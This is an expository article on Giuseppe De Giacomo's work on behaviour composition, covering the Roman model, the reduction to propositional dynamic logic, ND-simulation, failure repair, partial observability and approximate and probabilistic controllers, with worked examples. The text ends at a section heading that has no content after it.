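# Giuseppe De Giacomo's work on behaviour composition: building a controller from available modules

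## Composing web services from finite-state machines (2003 to 2005)

Behaviour composition is a problem in formal methods and automated planning. Several modules already exist, each with its own internal states and limits on what it can do and when. The problem is to find a program that coordinates them so that together they act like a desired module that nobody has built, or to establish that no such program exists. Daniela Berardi illustrated it with an online music shop in *Automatic Composition of e-Services*, a set of slides from her doctoral years in Rome. A customer wants to search for a song, select it, listen to it, put it in a cart and buy it. No existing service does all of this, but a jukebox service can search, select and play, and a bank service can handle the cart and the purchase. A program can act as the shop by passing each of the customer's requests to the jukebox or the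 bank when that service can accept it.

Giuseppe De Giacomo has worked on this problem since 2003. He is a professor of computer science at Oxford, formerly at Sapienza University in Rome, according to the University of Oxford's page *Giuseppe De Giacomo*. He began with web services, co-writing papers with Berardi, Diego Calvanese, Maurizio Lenzerini and Massimo Mecella. From about 2007 he worked mainly with Sebastian Sardina and Fabio Patrizi on modules whose reactions the controller cannot predict. More recently he has worked with Marco Favorito and Luciana Silo on probabilities and on goals in temporal logic.

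### The Roman model

A web service is a program that other programs can call over a network. Its description, usually written in a language called WSDL, lists its operations and the format of its messages, but not the order in which a client may call the operations. De Giacomo, Mecella and Patrizi (2014), in *Automated Service Composition Based on Behaviors*, give the example of a service that provides stock quotes only to clients who have logged in. Its operation list contains "authenticate" and "quote" but doesn't show which comes first. Two services can have identical lists but accept different sequences of calls.

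Berardi, Calvanese and colleagues (2003), in *Automatic Composition of E-services That Export Their Behavior*, therefore described a service by its behaviour, as a finite-state machine. Such a machine, here called an available behaviour, has five parts:

- Σ, a finite set of actions, which all the machines share;
- S, a finite set of states;
- s₀, the initial state;
- δ, a partial function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and has no value where the behaviour cannot perform that action;
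- F, the set of final states, in which a client may safely stop.

The target behaviour is a machine of the same form but has no software behind it, so an available behaviour has to carry out each of its actions. The machines share a set of actions, which requires prior agreement that an action such as "listen" means the same thing in every machine.

The target specifies which requests the client may make at each point. In the running example of the 2003 paper, a client can search for a song by author or by title, must then listen to a song, and can then search again or stop. The target rules out listening before searching, but it leaves the kind of search to the client, because that choice depends on what the client learns along the way, and the machine does not represent search results. The longer journal version, *Automatic Service Composition Based on Behavioral Descriptions* (Berardi,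 Calvanese and colleagues, 2004), contrasts this with the planning methods of the time, in which the client states a goal once, the planner returns a procedure for reaching it, and the client has no further say. In the Roman model the client picks an action, sees the result, and picks again, possibly for ever, so the coordinating program must be ready for every request that the target allows. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues explain in *Automatic Service Composition and Synthesis* that the target must be deterministic because the client should control it completely. In the 2003 paper the available behaviours are deterministic as well, a restriction that later work removed.

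The coordinating program is called the controller, or the orchestrator in the service papers. De Giacomo defines it in his lecture slides *Composition* as a function P(h, a) = i, where h is the history (the sequence of actions so far), a is the action the client has just requested, and i is the available behaviour that will perform it. The controller's choice can depend on all past actions but not on future ones. Because every machine is deterministic, the history and the controller's earlier choices determine each machine's current state.

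A controller is a composition if it meets two conditions after every history that the target allows:

1. For each action the target allows next, the behaviour that the controller picks can perform that action from its current state.
2. Whenever the target is in a final state, all the available behaviours are in final states too.

The second condition is needed because the client may stop at any final state of the target, and stopping there should not leave, for example, a payment service halfway through a transaction.

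The 2003 paper puts the same idea in terms of trees. The target is unfolded into the infinite tree of all its possible runs, and each step is labelled with whatever performs it. Along any path from the root, the steps each behaviour performs must form a legal run of its own machine. Unlike in De Giacomo's later definition, a label could name several behaviours, all performing the same action at once.

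### A small example

Let the target allow a, and after it either b or c. Three behaviours are available, and every state of every machine is final.

| Machine | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Target | a, then b or c |
| S1 | a, then b |
| S2 | a, then c |
| S3 | c |

The client's first request can only be a, and both S1 and S2 can perform it. If the controller picks S1, it will then be ready for b, and S3 has been ready for c from the start, so either request will succeed. The whole composition is P(empty history, a) = S1, P(a, b) = S1 and P(a, c) = S3.

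Now suppose the controller picks S2. It can still fulfil a request for c but not one for b, because only S1 can ever perform b, and S1 must first perform an a, which the target will not request again.

Both choices look equally good at the first request. A controller that hands each action to any behaviour able to perform it will sometimes fail, so its builder has to consider all the requests that could follow before choosing the first delegation. Final states can also rule out a composition. If the middle state of S1 were not final, the composition above would fail, because the client may stop after a and c, before S1 has performed b.

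Without S3 there is no composition. If S1 performs a, nothing can then serve c, and if S2 performs a, nothing can then serve b. Later work on probabilities examined how often a controller can still succeed in this case. The result depends on the rule that only one behaviour performs each action. Under the 2003 definition, the controller could send a to both S1 and S2, then use whichever one the client's next request needs. This does little harm if a is a search, but could be a problem if a places an order, because the order would be placed twice.

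Gerede, Hull and colleagues discussed nearly the same case in *Automated Composition of E-services* (2004). Their target lets a customer buy an item and then pay by money order or credit card. One available service sells items and takes only money orders, and another sells items and takes only credit cards. Each may stop only after payment, so buying from both does not help, and the Roman model has no composition. They proposed "lookahead", in which the controller receives some of the client's future requests before it delegates the current one. This differs from considering all possible futures at design time. Knowing one further request is enough for the shop. They also proved that the levels of lookahead form a strict hierarchy, so more lookahead makes more targets achievable. The drawback is that the client must commit to the next request before seeing the result of the current one, and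 letting the client wait was a large part of the original model's purpose.

### The reduction to propositional dynamic logic

The 2003 paper translates the whole problem into one formula of deterministic propositional dynamic logic. Trying out controllers one by one would not work, because a controller is a function on histories and there are in general infinitely many such functions. Propositional dynamic logic is a logic for reasoning about programs, in which ⟨a⟩φ holds if action a can lead to a state where φ is true, and [a]φ holds if φ is true after every terminating execution of a. In the deterministic variant, an action leads from a state to at most one next state. A formula is satisfiable if some structure of states and transitions, called a model, makes it true.

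The formula has a proposition for each state of each machine, a proposition Fⱼ for "machine j is in a final state" (with the target as machine 0), and a proposition movedᵢ for "behaviour i performed the last action". The prefix [u] makes a condition hold now and after every possible sequence of actions. For the small example, write t₀ and t₁ for the first two states of the target, and p₀ and p₁ for those of S1. Typical parts of the formula are then:

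- [u](t₀ → ⟨a⟩true ∧ [a]t₁). Whenever the target is in t₀, action a must be possible and must lead to t₁.
- [u](p₀ → [a]((moved₁ ∧ p₁) ∨ (¬moved₁ ∧ p₀))). After an a, either S1 performed it and advanced, or S1 stayed where it was.
- [u](p₀ → [b](¬moved₁ ∧ p₀)). In p₀ S1 cannot perform b, so if a b happens there, S1 took no part in it.
- [u](⟨b⟩true → [b](moved₁ ∨ moved₂ ∨ moved₃)). At least one behaviour performs each b.
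- [u](F₀ → F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ F₃). When the target may stop, so may everything else.

Further parts put every machine in its initial state at the start and prevent a machine from being in two states at once. (In the 2003 version the third kind of condition lacked the requirement that the behaviour stay in its state, so a model could shift an idle behaviour to a new state. The journal version adds it.)

The formula leaves the values of the moved propositions open, and finding those values means finding the delegations. Suppose a solver working on the small example tries having only S2 perform a. The target is then in t₁, where b must be possible, so at least one behaviour must be able to perform it. None can, because S1 and S3 are still in their initial states and S2 is waiting for c. All three moved propositions must therefore be false after b, which contradicts the requirement that at least one be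 true. The solver backtracks, lets S1 perform a, and finds a model. Adding the condition that no two moved propositions are true together ensures that only one behaviour performs each action. With that condition and without S3, the formula has no model.

Berardi and colleagues proved that the formula is satisfiable exactly when a composition exists. The labelled tree of a composition is itself a model of the formula. Conversely, any model unfolds into a tree, and the moved propositions supply its labels. The method is therefore sound and complete, and it always terminates, either returning a composition or reporting that none exists.

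A second theorem shows that whenever a target can be realised, a finite controller is enough, even though the definition places no limit on a controller's memory. Every satisfiable formula of this logic has a finite model, at most exponentially larger than the formula, and a finite controller can be read off from that model. In the music example, the solver produces a model with five states, which standard minimisation reduces to a controller with three. The target has only two states, which do not record which service did the search. The controller needs a third because it must send "listen" to that same service.

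The formula grows only polynomially with the machines, but deciding whether it is satisfiable takes exponential time in the worst case. Berardi and colleagues noted that some compositions are also exponentially large. They conjectured that the problem itself requires exponential time in the worst case, which Muscholl and Walukiewicz proved in 2007. Gerede and colleagues used automata instead of logic and gave a more exact bound. For deterministic services and a fixed amount of lookahead, the time is polynomial in the sizes of the machines and exponential in the number of services, so many small services are harder to compose than a few large ones.

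The group built a prototype called ESC. It translates the problem into a description logic, which is closely related to propositional dynamic logic and already had fast solvers. Those solvers could determine whether a composition existed but did not return the model, so the group wrote its own solver. The journal version reports tests with up to 10 services of roughly 10 to 20 states each. It describes the performance as good for unoptimised software but gives no running times, so the claim is hard to assess.

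The larger gap was that the machines track which action happened but not what data it returned. According to the journal version, adding data naively would make the complexity of composition unacceptable, since it would be exponential in the amount of data, which is usually huge compared with the services. In 2005 Berardi, Calvanese, De Giacomo and Mecella, joined by Richard Hull, published first results on services that share a database. They showed that composition remains decidable under suitable assumptions about how the services query and change the database.

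### The name and the award

Hull, then at Bell Labs, also named the model. De Giacomo credits him on the first page of his slides, and the 2004 paper by Gerede, Hull and colleagues already used the term "Roman model". All five members of the 2003 group worked at Sapienza at the time. In a survey talk, *Web services composition*, Hull (2005) compared the Roman model with two rival models, one describing how services affect the world and the other describing the messages they exchange. He called the reduction to propositional dynamic logic "a powerful composition result".

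The 2003 paper appeared at the first International Conference on Service Oriented Computing (ICSOC). At ICSOC 2013, it won the prize that Sapienza's records list as Berardi, Calvanese and colleagues (2013), *ICSOC 10th Anniversary, most influential paper published from 2003 to 2012*.

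## Modules whose next state the controller cannot predict (2007 to 2013)

In the original Roman model, a controller that remembers which actions it gave to which machine always knows the state of every machine. This is rarely possible with physical devices. A robot arm may or may not run out of paint when it paints a block, and the controller finds out only afterwards. Berardi, Calvanese and De Giacomo (2005), in *Composition of Services with Nondeterministic Observable Behavior*, had already allowed an action to have several possible next states. They called this nondeterminism "devilish" because the orchestrator cannot choose the outcome and has to be ready for the worst one.

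In 2007 De Giacomo and Sardina, in *Automatic Synthesis of New Behaviors from a Library of Available Behaviors*, took the problem beyond web services to devices and software agents that act in a common world. Their definitions differ from those of 2003 in three ways:

- The transitions of an available behaviour form a relation instead of a function, so an action may lead from one state to any of several.
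- All the behaviours share an environment, which is itself a finite-state machine and may be nondeterministic. An action is possible only if both the behaviour and the environment have a transition for it. A behaviour's transition can also carry a guard, which is a condition on the environment's state.
- After each action the controller observes the new state of every behaviour and of the environment. It is still a function P(h, a) = i, but the history h now records states as well as actions, because the actions alone no longer determine the states.

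The target remains deterministic. A composition now has to serve every sequence of requests the target allows, whatever the behaviours and the environment do.

De Giacomo and Sardina still solved the problem by translating it into propositional dynamic logic. A year later, in *Behavior Composition in the Presence of Failure*, Sardina, Patrizi and De Giacomo instead compared the target's states directly with the system's. *Automatic behavior composition synthesis* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardiña, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2013) gave the full theory with proofs.

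### The painting arms

All three papers use versions of one example, a workshop that processes blocks one at a time. The workshop prepares a block, cleans it if necessary, paints it and disposes of it, then recharges the water and paint tanks by pressing a single button. Three arms can each do part of this work, but none can do all of it. In the 2013 version the machines are as follows.

| Machine | Transitions |
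|---|---|
| Target | t1: prepare → t2. t2: clean → t3, or paint → t4. t3: paint → t4. t4: dispose → t5. t5: recharge → t1 |
| B1 | a1: dispose or recharge → a1, clean → a2 (only if the tank holds water). a2: recharge → a2, dispose → a1 |
| B2 | b1: prepare → b2. b2: clean → b1, paint → b1 or b3. b3: recharge → b1, prepare → b4. b4: clean → b3 |
| B3 | c1: recharge → c2. c2: prepare → c2, paint → c1 |

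The environment has four states, e1 to e4. The tank has water only in e1 and e2, and a block is ready for processing in e2 and e3. Cleaning in e2 may or may not empty the tank, so it leads to e2 or e3. Everything starts in the state numbered 1, and every state is final.

Controller P1 gives "prepare" and "paint" to B2, and "clean" and "dispose" to B1. It gives "recharge" to B1 if painting left B2 in b1, and to B2 if painting left it in b3. P1 is a composition, but Sardina and colleagues point out that a variant in which B1 always recharges is not. B2 could then start the next block in b3, and preparing that block would take it to b4, where it can clean but not paint. B3 could not paint it either, because it would still be in c1.

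Controller P2 gives "paint" and "recharge" to B3 instead. Suppose the client requests "prepare", then "clean", then "paint". B2 prepares the block and B1 cleans it, but B3 is still in c1, where it can only recharge. P2 therefore fails at the third request, although B2 was in b2 and could have painted the block.

### ND-simulation

The method builds on simulation, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971. One machine simulates another if it can match each of the other's moves, step by step and without knowing the later moves. The ordinary definition is too weak here because the system's matching move may have several outcomes. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore defined a variant called ND-simulation.

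It relates a target state ⟨t, e⟩, in which e is the state of the environment, to a system state ⟨b₁, …, bₙ, e′⟩. A relation R is an ND-simulation if every pair in it meets three conditions:

1. The environment is in the same state on both sides, so e = e′.
2. If t is final, all of b₁, …, bₙ are final.
3. For each action that the target can request, there is a behaviour k that can perform it, and every pair of states that may result is again in R. The same k must suit every outcome, and the two sides of a resulting pair must agree on what happened to the environment.

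The third condition is there because the controller picks k before it sees the outcome, so it must pick the same arm whether or not cleaning empties the tank.

Because R appears in its own definition, the conditions cannot test a pair in isolation. The algorithm begins with too many pairs and removes the bad ones:

1. Take all pairs that meet conditions 1 and 2.
2. Delete every pair in which the target can request some action for which no behaviour meets condition 3, counting only the pairs that are left.
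3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.

There are finitely many pairs and the algorithm never adds one, so it must stop. The result is the largest ND-simulation, which contains all the others.

For the painting arms, step 1 leaves 320 pairs (five target states, 2 × 4 × 2 combinations of arm states and four environment states). P1's rule about recharging follows from the deletions. The first pass deletes the pair of t2 with (a1, b4, c1) in e2, because the client may request "paint" and no arm can do it. The second pass deletes the pair of t1 with (a1, b3, c1) in e1, because only B2 can prepare the block, and doing so leads to the pair just deleted. The third pass checks the pair of t5 with (a1, b3, c1) in e1. B1 could press the recharge button, but that leads to the second deleted pair. B2 can also press it and moves to b1, which is safe, so the pair stays.

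The main theorem is that a composition exists exactly when the pair of initial states is in the largest ND-simulation. One direction follows from condition 3. If the current pair is in the relation, the controller can always choose a behaviour that keeps the next pair in it, so it never gets stuck. For the other direction, if some controller works, the pairs of states that can arise while it runs meet all three conditions. These pairs therefore form an ND-simulation, so the largest one contains them, including the initial pair.

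### The controller generator

The surviving pairs describe more than one controller. For a pair σ and a requested action a, let ω(σ, a) be the set of all behaviours that satisfy condition 3. The pairs and ω form the controller generator, a finite machine that takes each request and returns every behaviour that can safely perform it.

When the target requests "recharge" with B1 in a1, B3 in c1 and the environment in e1, the generator returns B1 and B3 if B2 is in b1, and B2 and B3 if B2 is in b3. P1 picks B1 in the first case and B2 in the second. A controller that always picks B3 is equally safe at this step, as long as B3's state c2 counts as final.

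De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a controller is a composition exactly when it picks from ω at every step. Because a controller may base its picks on the entire history, there can be uncountably many compositions, but one finite structure describes them all. A finite controller is enough, since it can make the same pick whenever the same pair recurs.

The 2003 method returned a single composition. With the generator, a controller can wait for each request before choosing and take into account which arm is free.

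### The cost

The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of pairs, but that number grows exponentially with the number of behaviours. Ten behaviours with four states each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, before counting the environment and the target, and an eleventh would multiply that by four. For a fixed number of behaviours, the running time is polynomial in the number of states per behaviour. Gerede and colleagues had found the same pattern for deterministic services in 2004. The known bound for the logic-based method was exponential in the number of states as well as the number of behaviours, though De Giacomo and colleagues concede in a footnote that a closer analysis of the logic's solvers might improve it.

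Every algorithm for behaviour composition takes exponential time in the worst case. Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2008) proved in *A lower bound on web services composition* that this holds even if all the services are deterministic, there is no environment, and the services do not communicate with each other.

Their proof encodes a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input. The machine chooses some of its moves and an opponent chooses the rest. Two services keep track of each tape cell. The client's requests represent the opponent's moves, and the controller makes the machine's own moves by choosing which of the two services performs a shared action. A composition exists exactly when the machine can run for ever.

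Muscholl and Walukiewicz also showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if each action belongs to only one service. The controller then has no choices to make, and each service can be compared with the target separately. The difficulty comes from overlap between the services, which also gives a controller alternatives when something breaks.

### Failures

A behaviour's machine specifies what the device will do. Sardina and colleagues considered five ways in which a device can deviate from that specification. With earlier methods, the only general response was to compute a new controller from scratch.

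| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| A behaviour freezes for a while, then resumes in the same state | Pick another behaviour from ω, or wait if there is none |
| A behaviour jumps to a state that its transitions do not allow | Check that the new pair is in the relation, and carry on |
| The environment jumps in the same way | The same check, with the environment updated on both sides |
| A behaviour dies | Shrink the old relation |
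| A dead behaviour comes back | Extend the old relation |

The first three need no recomputation. The largest ND-simulation does not depend on where the system started, so it is still correct after an unexpected change of state. Suppose someone refills the empty tank while the target is in t3 and the arms are in (a2, b2, c1). The environment moves from e3 to e2, the new pair of target and system states is in the relation, and B2 can go on to paint the block. If the pair were not in the relation, no controller could guarantee the target from that point.

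When a behaviour becomes permanently unavailable, the controller can keep running, but it works only as long as the client never needs that behaviour. To restore the guarantee, the repair procedure removes the lost behaviour's state from every pair. The resulting set contains the new largest ND-simulation but may also contain pairs that relied on the lost behaviour, so the deletion algorithm has to run again. It starts from this smaller set instead of from all pairs, and never rechecks a pair that it rejected before.

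Suppose B2 breaks down in b3, just after painting a block. B1 disposes of the block and B3 presses the recharge button, which takes B3 to c2. B3 can then prepare and paint every later block, while B1 does the cleaning and disposal. B1 and B3 could not have begun the work alone, because the target starts with "prepare" and B3 has to recharge before it can prepare anything. They can take over only because B2 broke down at a point where B3 could recharge before the next "prepare".

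A returning behaviour is easier to handle, because adding a behaviour never reduces what the others can do. Every old pair remains valid whatever state the returning behaviour is in, so the algorithm accepts these pairs and tests only the rest. The same shortcut works for a behaviour that is new to the system.

De Giacomo and colleagues expect these repairs to need fewer passes than starting over, but they report no measurements, and their implementation does not include the repair procedures. They also assume that some other mechanism can tell the failures apart. In practice, an arm that has frozen may be hard to distinguish from one that has died, and the two need different responses.

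A designer could instead model failures from the start by giving each arm a "broken" state that it may enter at any time. The controller would then have to guarantee the target even if arms broke at the worst moment, and often no controller could. The repair approach gives a weaker guarantee, which covers the target only while the contracts hold. After a breach, it determines what can still be guaranteed.

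### A game against the devices

The same problem can be stated as a two-player game. In each round, the first player chooses the outcome of the previous action from those the machines allow, then requests a new action that the target allows. The second player, the controller, chooses a behaviour to perform it. The controller loses if it ever chooses a behaviour that cannot perform the action, or if the target reaches a final state while some behaviour is not in one. This is a safety game, in which the controller wins by avoiding bad states forever. De Giacomo and Patrizi had used such a reduction in 2009, in *Automated Composition of Nondeterministic Stateful Services*. Later work on temporal-logic goals uses games in which the controller must reach a good state.

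The standard algorithm for safety games closely resembles the one for ND-simulation. It starts with the set W of all game states that are not yet lost. It removes each state where the first player has a move after which every reply leaves W, and repeats this until W stops shrinking. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a target state and a system state are in the largest ND-simulation exactly when the controller can win from them, and that the controller generator can be obtained directly from W. The worst-case complexity is the same as before.

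The practical advantage is that programs for solving such games already existed. The group used TLV (Temporal Logic Verifier), which stores sets of states as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams instead of listing each state. On the painting arms, TLV reported 0.11 seconds of processor time and produced an automaton with 16 states and 21 transitions. The whole run took less than half a second on a mid-priced laptop from 2011.

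B3 does nothing in any of those 16 states. The TLV code counts only a1, b1, c1 and t1 as final, whereas the main text treats every state as final. Recharging would move B3 to c2, a non-final state, just as the target returns to its final state t1, which breaks the rule about final states. B3 can therefore never recharge, which means it can never prepare or paint. Under the same rule, B1 and B3 could not take over from a broken B2.

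Ramirez, Yadav and Sardina (2013), in *Behavior Composition as Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*, ran what they believed to be the first serious experiments on behaviour composition. They treated composition as a planning problem in which actions have uncertain effects, and compared a general-purpose planner with two game solvers on a range of non-trivial problems. They concluded that existing tools could already handle problems "of significant complexity", despite the exponential worst case. De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina (2014), in *Building Virtual Behaviors from Partially Controllable Available Behaviors in Nondeterministic Environments*, later summarised the 2013 paper's theoretical result that compositions correspond to a standard type of solution in this kind of planning.

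### What the controller has to see

P1 works only because the controller can see whether B2 is in b1 or b3. De Giacomo and Sardina suggest that a sensor light on the arm could show this. They defend full observability by arguing that the machines are already abstractions of the real devices. A designer who wants to hide a detail can leave it out of the machine and let its effects appear as nondeterminism.

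This is a reasonable answer for details whose effects show up as soon as the action ends, but it does not cover a fact that stays hidden and matters later. Suppose the workshop has only B1 and B2, and B2 has no light. After painting, B2 is in b1 or b3, and the controller cannot determine which. If the controller has B2 recharge, B2 may be in b1, where it cannot. If B1 recharges instead, B2 may be in b3 and unable to paint the next block. No controller is therefore safe, although P1 would work with the same two arms and a light. Adding B3 also solves the problem, because B3 can take over the recharging, preparing and painting, so B2's state no longer matters.

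*Composition of Partially Observable Services Exporting their Behaviour* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Patrizi, 2009) addresses the general case. It replaces each service's state with a belief state, the set of states the service could be in given the actions and observations so far. A service may perform an action only if every state in the set allows it, and it counts as final only if every state in the set is final. The new services are fully observable because the controller can always work out the belief state. The earlier algorithms therefore apply unchanged, and the paper proves that these algorithms find a composition whenever one exists for the original services.

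The problem can still be solved in exponential time, but that time is now also exponential in the number of states of each service. A service with four states can have up to 15 belief states, so ten such services can have 15¹⁰ joint belief states, about 577 billion, compared with about a million joint states when the controller can observe every service's state.

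## What to do when no exact composition exists (2011 to 2023)

The methods of 2003 to 2013 either return a controller that serves every sequence of requests or report that none exists. A report that none exists is of little use to a designer. In the small example from 2003 without S3, where S1 offers a then b and S2 offers a then c, a controller that always assigns a to S1 still satisfies every client who then asks for b. Stroeder and Pagnucco raised the issue in 2009 and suggested searching for approximate controllers. Yadav, Felli and colleagues note in *Supremal Realizability of Behaviors with Uncontrollable Exogenous Events* (2013) that Stroeder and Pagnucco did not define what makes an approximation close.

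### Keeping as much of the target as possible

Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Qualitative Approximate Behavior Composition*, proposed shrinking the target until an exact composition exists. The smaller target has to meet two conditions:

1. The original target simulates it, so it never allows anything that the original does not.
2. The available behaviours can realize it completely.

The aim is to find the largest target of this kind, meaning one that no other such target strictly extends.

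One way to shrink a target is to delete requests, such as c, but Yadav and Sardina found that the client can often keep both options by choosing between them earlier. In their smaller target, one state can have several transitions with the same action, so the client requests a transition instead of just an action. The result for S1 and S2 is as follows.

| Machine | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Original target | t0: a → t1. t1: b → t2, or c → t3 |
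| Largest realizable target | u0: a → u1, or a → u2. u1: b → u3. u2: c → u4 |

A client who wants b requests the a that leads to u1, and the controller gives it to S1. A client who wants c requests the other a, which the controller gives to S2. Both sequences are still available, and the client loses only the freedom to choose between b and c after seeing the result of a. The two targets allow the same sequences, but only one has a composition, so the definition compares targets by simulation and not by their sets of sequences.

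In this example the effect is the same as one step of the lookahead that Gerede and colleagues proposed in 2004. With lookahead, however, the client must announce its next request at every step, while with the largest realizable target it must commit early only where the available behaviours make this necessary.

The largest realizable target is unique, apart from different ways of writing down the same behaviour. A designer can combine any two realizable targets by letting the client's first request determine which one to follow from then on. The combination is also realizable and contains both, so two different targets cannot both be the largest.

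If all the behaviours are deterministic, computing it is simple. Yadav and colleagues, who included De Giacomo, proved that running the target and the behaviours side by side is enough, with one transition for every possible delegation of every allowed action. In the example, delegating a to S1 leads to u1, and delegating a to S2 leads to u2. The construction takes time exponential in the number of behaviours and polynomial in their sizes.

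Nondeterministic behaviours are harder to handle because the client cannot see their states. Suppose the only behaviour can perform a, after which it is unpredictably ready either for b or for c, and the target allows a and c in any order. The client cannot tell whether c is available after a, so the largest realizable target is a single a. Running the target and the behaviour side by side misses this, because it allows c after a whenever the behaviour happens to be ready for it. Yadav and colleagues compute the largest realizable target using belief states, much as the 2009 work on partially observable services did, but each belief state is now a set of joint states. The target allows a request only if some behaviour can serve it from every joint state in the set. With n behaviours of k states each, there can be up to 2 to the power kⁿ such sets. They conjecture that this growth is unavoidable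 in the worst case, which would make finding the largest realizable target harder than finding an exact composition.

They also covered events that happen without any request. In their example, a projector's bulb may fuse at any time after the projector warms up, and an error may occur if the client sets the video source before warming it up. The target allows for a fused bulb followed by a repair, but not for an error. If the client can see that the bulb has fused, the largest realizable target keeps the repair and requires the client to warm up the projector before setting the source. If the client can't see this, the largest realizable target stops once the speaker is on and the projector is warm, because the client wouldn't know whether to ask for a repair.

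Felli, Yadav and Sardina (2016), in *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition*, derived the same targets using a method from control engineering. Supervisory control theory dates from the 1980s and deals with systems, such as production lines, that generate events. A supervisor can disable some of these events but must accept the rest. Felli and colleagues represent each round of composition as a request, a delegation and the chosen behaviour's new state. Only the delegation is controllable, and the supervisors that can always complete a round correspond to the compositions. To find the largest realizable target, they make the requests controllable too. The supervisor then disables every request that nothing could serve, such as c after S1 has performed a, and the remaining requests form the new target. This version works only for deterministic behaviours, but it lets designers use existing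 supervisory-control software.

In 2017 Brafman, De Giacomo, Sardina and a fourth co-author objected in *Service Composition in Stochastic Settings* that the client of such a target has to foresee its own future requests. De Giacomo and Sardina had also co-written the 2013 paper. The objection is serious for services such as the online music shop, where each request depends on the results of the last, but less so for a factory, where the production plan may fix the order of requests in advance. Brafman and colleagues added that the largest realizable target doesn't account for some requests being more important or more likely than others.

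### Probabilities and rewards

The alternative is to keep the target unchanged and look for the controller that does best on average. Yadav and Sardina (2011) were the first to do this, in *Decision Theoretic Behavior Composition*. They assigned probabilities to the client's requests, the behaviours' reactions and the environment's changes, and a reward to each request. A controller earns the reward if it serves the request, earns nothing if it declines, and loses the same amount if it gives the request to a behaviour that cannot perform it.

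Their example is a garden that three robots maintain. The target requests cleaning, then plucking (30% of the time) or watering (70%), and then emptying the bins and buckets. The cleaning robot's bucket fills up in 90% of cleaning sessions, and that robot can perform "empty" only when its bucket is full. A second robot can water and pluck, but it can perform "empty" only after plucking. If the bucket does not fill and the target then requests watering, no robot can perform the final "empty". This happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of first rounds, so no exact composition exists.

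The optimal controller still plans ahead. In one situation, both the cleaning robot and a third robot, which alternates between plucking and cleaning, could do the next cleaning. The controller picks the third robot because cleaning makes the third robot ready to pluck again, and the second robot cannot pluck until someone empties its bucket.

Yadav and Sardina proved that any exact composition is optimal in this sense. If none exists, the controller will sometimes get stuck, and something else has to reset the system. A client that uses the largest realizable target instead never gets stuck, and the designer doesn't need probabilities.

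Brafman and colleagues returned to the deterministic behaviours of 2003 and added two functions to the target:

- p(t, a), the probability that the client requests a when the target is in state t;
- r(t, a), the reward for serving that request, which is never negative.

A designer can supply the probabilities at first, and the system can later learn them from use. A discount factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward for the first request counts in full, the second is multiplied by λ, the third by λ², and so on. One can also read 1 − λ as the chance that the session ends after each step.

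They then turn the problem into a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities and earns rewards:

1. A state (s, t, a) records the states s of all the behaviours, the target's state t and the waiting request a. An extra initial state serves only to draw the first request.
2. In each state, the controller chooses a behaviour i.
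3. If i can perform a, the controller earns r(t, a). The behaviour and the target move to their next states, giving s′ and t′, and the next request a′ arrives with probability p(t′, a′).
4. If i cannot perform a, the controller earns nothing and the process stops.

The best achievable value V of a state therefore satisfies

V(s, t, a) = max over i of [ r(t, a) + λ × Σ p(t′, a′) V(s′, t′, a′) ],

where i ranges over the behaviours that can perform a, and the sum over the possible next requests a′. If no behaviour can perform a, V is 0. Standard solvers find the best choice in every state in time polynomial in the number of states, which again grows exponentially with the number of behaviours.

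For S1 and S2, suppose that after a the client requests b 90% of the time and c 10% of the time, that each served request earns 1, and that λ is 0.9. Giving a to S1 earns 1 at once and, nine times out of ten, a discounted reward for b:

1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.81.

Giving a to S2 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.09. The controller should pick S1, and it will then serve the whole session for 90% of clients without asking any of them to commit in advance. But if the reward for serving c were greater than 9, S2 would be the better choice, although most clients would then be disappointed.

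### Credit for partial service

The 2017 paper does not define a controller's value by this process. Its definition is

v(P) = E[ v(h) × real(P, h) ],

where h is a complete history of requests, v(h) is the discounted sum of its rewards, and real(P, h) is 1 if controller P can serve all of h and 0 otherwise. A history in which one request fails therefore counts for nothing, even if the controller served a thousand requests before it. The MDP credits those requests. Brafman and colleagues state that the two values are equal, and their proof that the MDP yields an optimal controller relies on this.

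The values already differ for S1 and S2. Under the definition, giving a to S1 is worth 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 instead of 1.81, because a client who asks for c no longer contributes the reward for a. S1 is still the better choice, so the difference does not change the decision here.

It matters more for long sessions. Suppose a target keeps requesting b or c forever, with equal probability, and some behaviour can always perform b but none can perform c. The paper does not discuss this case. The probability that a client makes n requests without asking for c is 0.5ⁿ, which tends to zero, so an infinite history contains a failure with probability 1. The definition therefore gives every controller the value 0, including one that refuses to serve b. In the MDP, the value V of a controller that serves b, measured before the first request, satisfies V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V), so V is about 0.91, while a controller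 that refuses b has value 0.

The optimal controller under the MDP can also differ from the one under the definition. Suppose the target requests a, then b or c with equal probability, then d, with reward 1 for each request and λ = 0.9. Behaviour X can perform a and then either b or c, but never d. Behaviour Y can perform only a, b and d, in that order. In the MDP, assigning a to X has value 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and assigning it to Y has value 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 1.855, so X is the better choice. Under the definition, X has value 0, because it never completes a session, and Y has value 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.355. The theorem that an optimal policy for the MDP gives an optimal controller is therefore false as written.

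Brafman and colleagues probably intended the MDP. Their abstract describes maximizing "the expected sum of values of user requests that can be serviced", which fits the MDP but not the formula. The formula also changed between versions. *Service Composition Under Probabilistic Requirements*, a workshop paper by Brafman, De Giacomo and colleagues from the same year, has no zero-or-one factor and uses only the expected value of realizable histories. Letting each history earn rewards up to its first failed request would repair the definition and make the equality hold.

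Counting only complete sessions makes sense for some services. For example, a traveller with a flight but no hotel may have to cancel the flight and pay for it. Brafman and colleagues suggest handling such cases inside the MDP by giving failure a negative reward that depends on how much work the services have to undo.

### Machines that break and cost money

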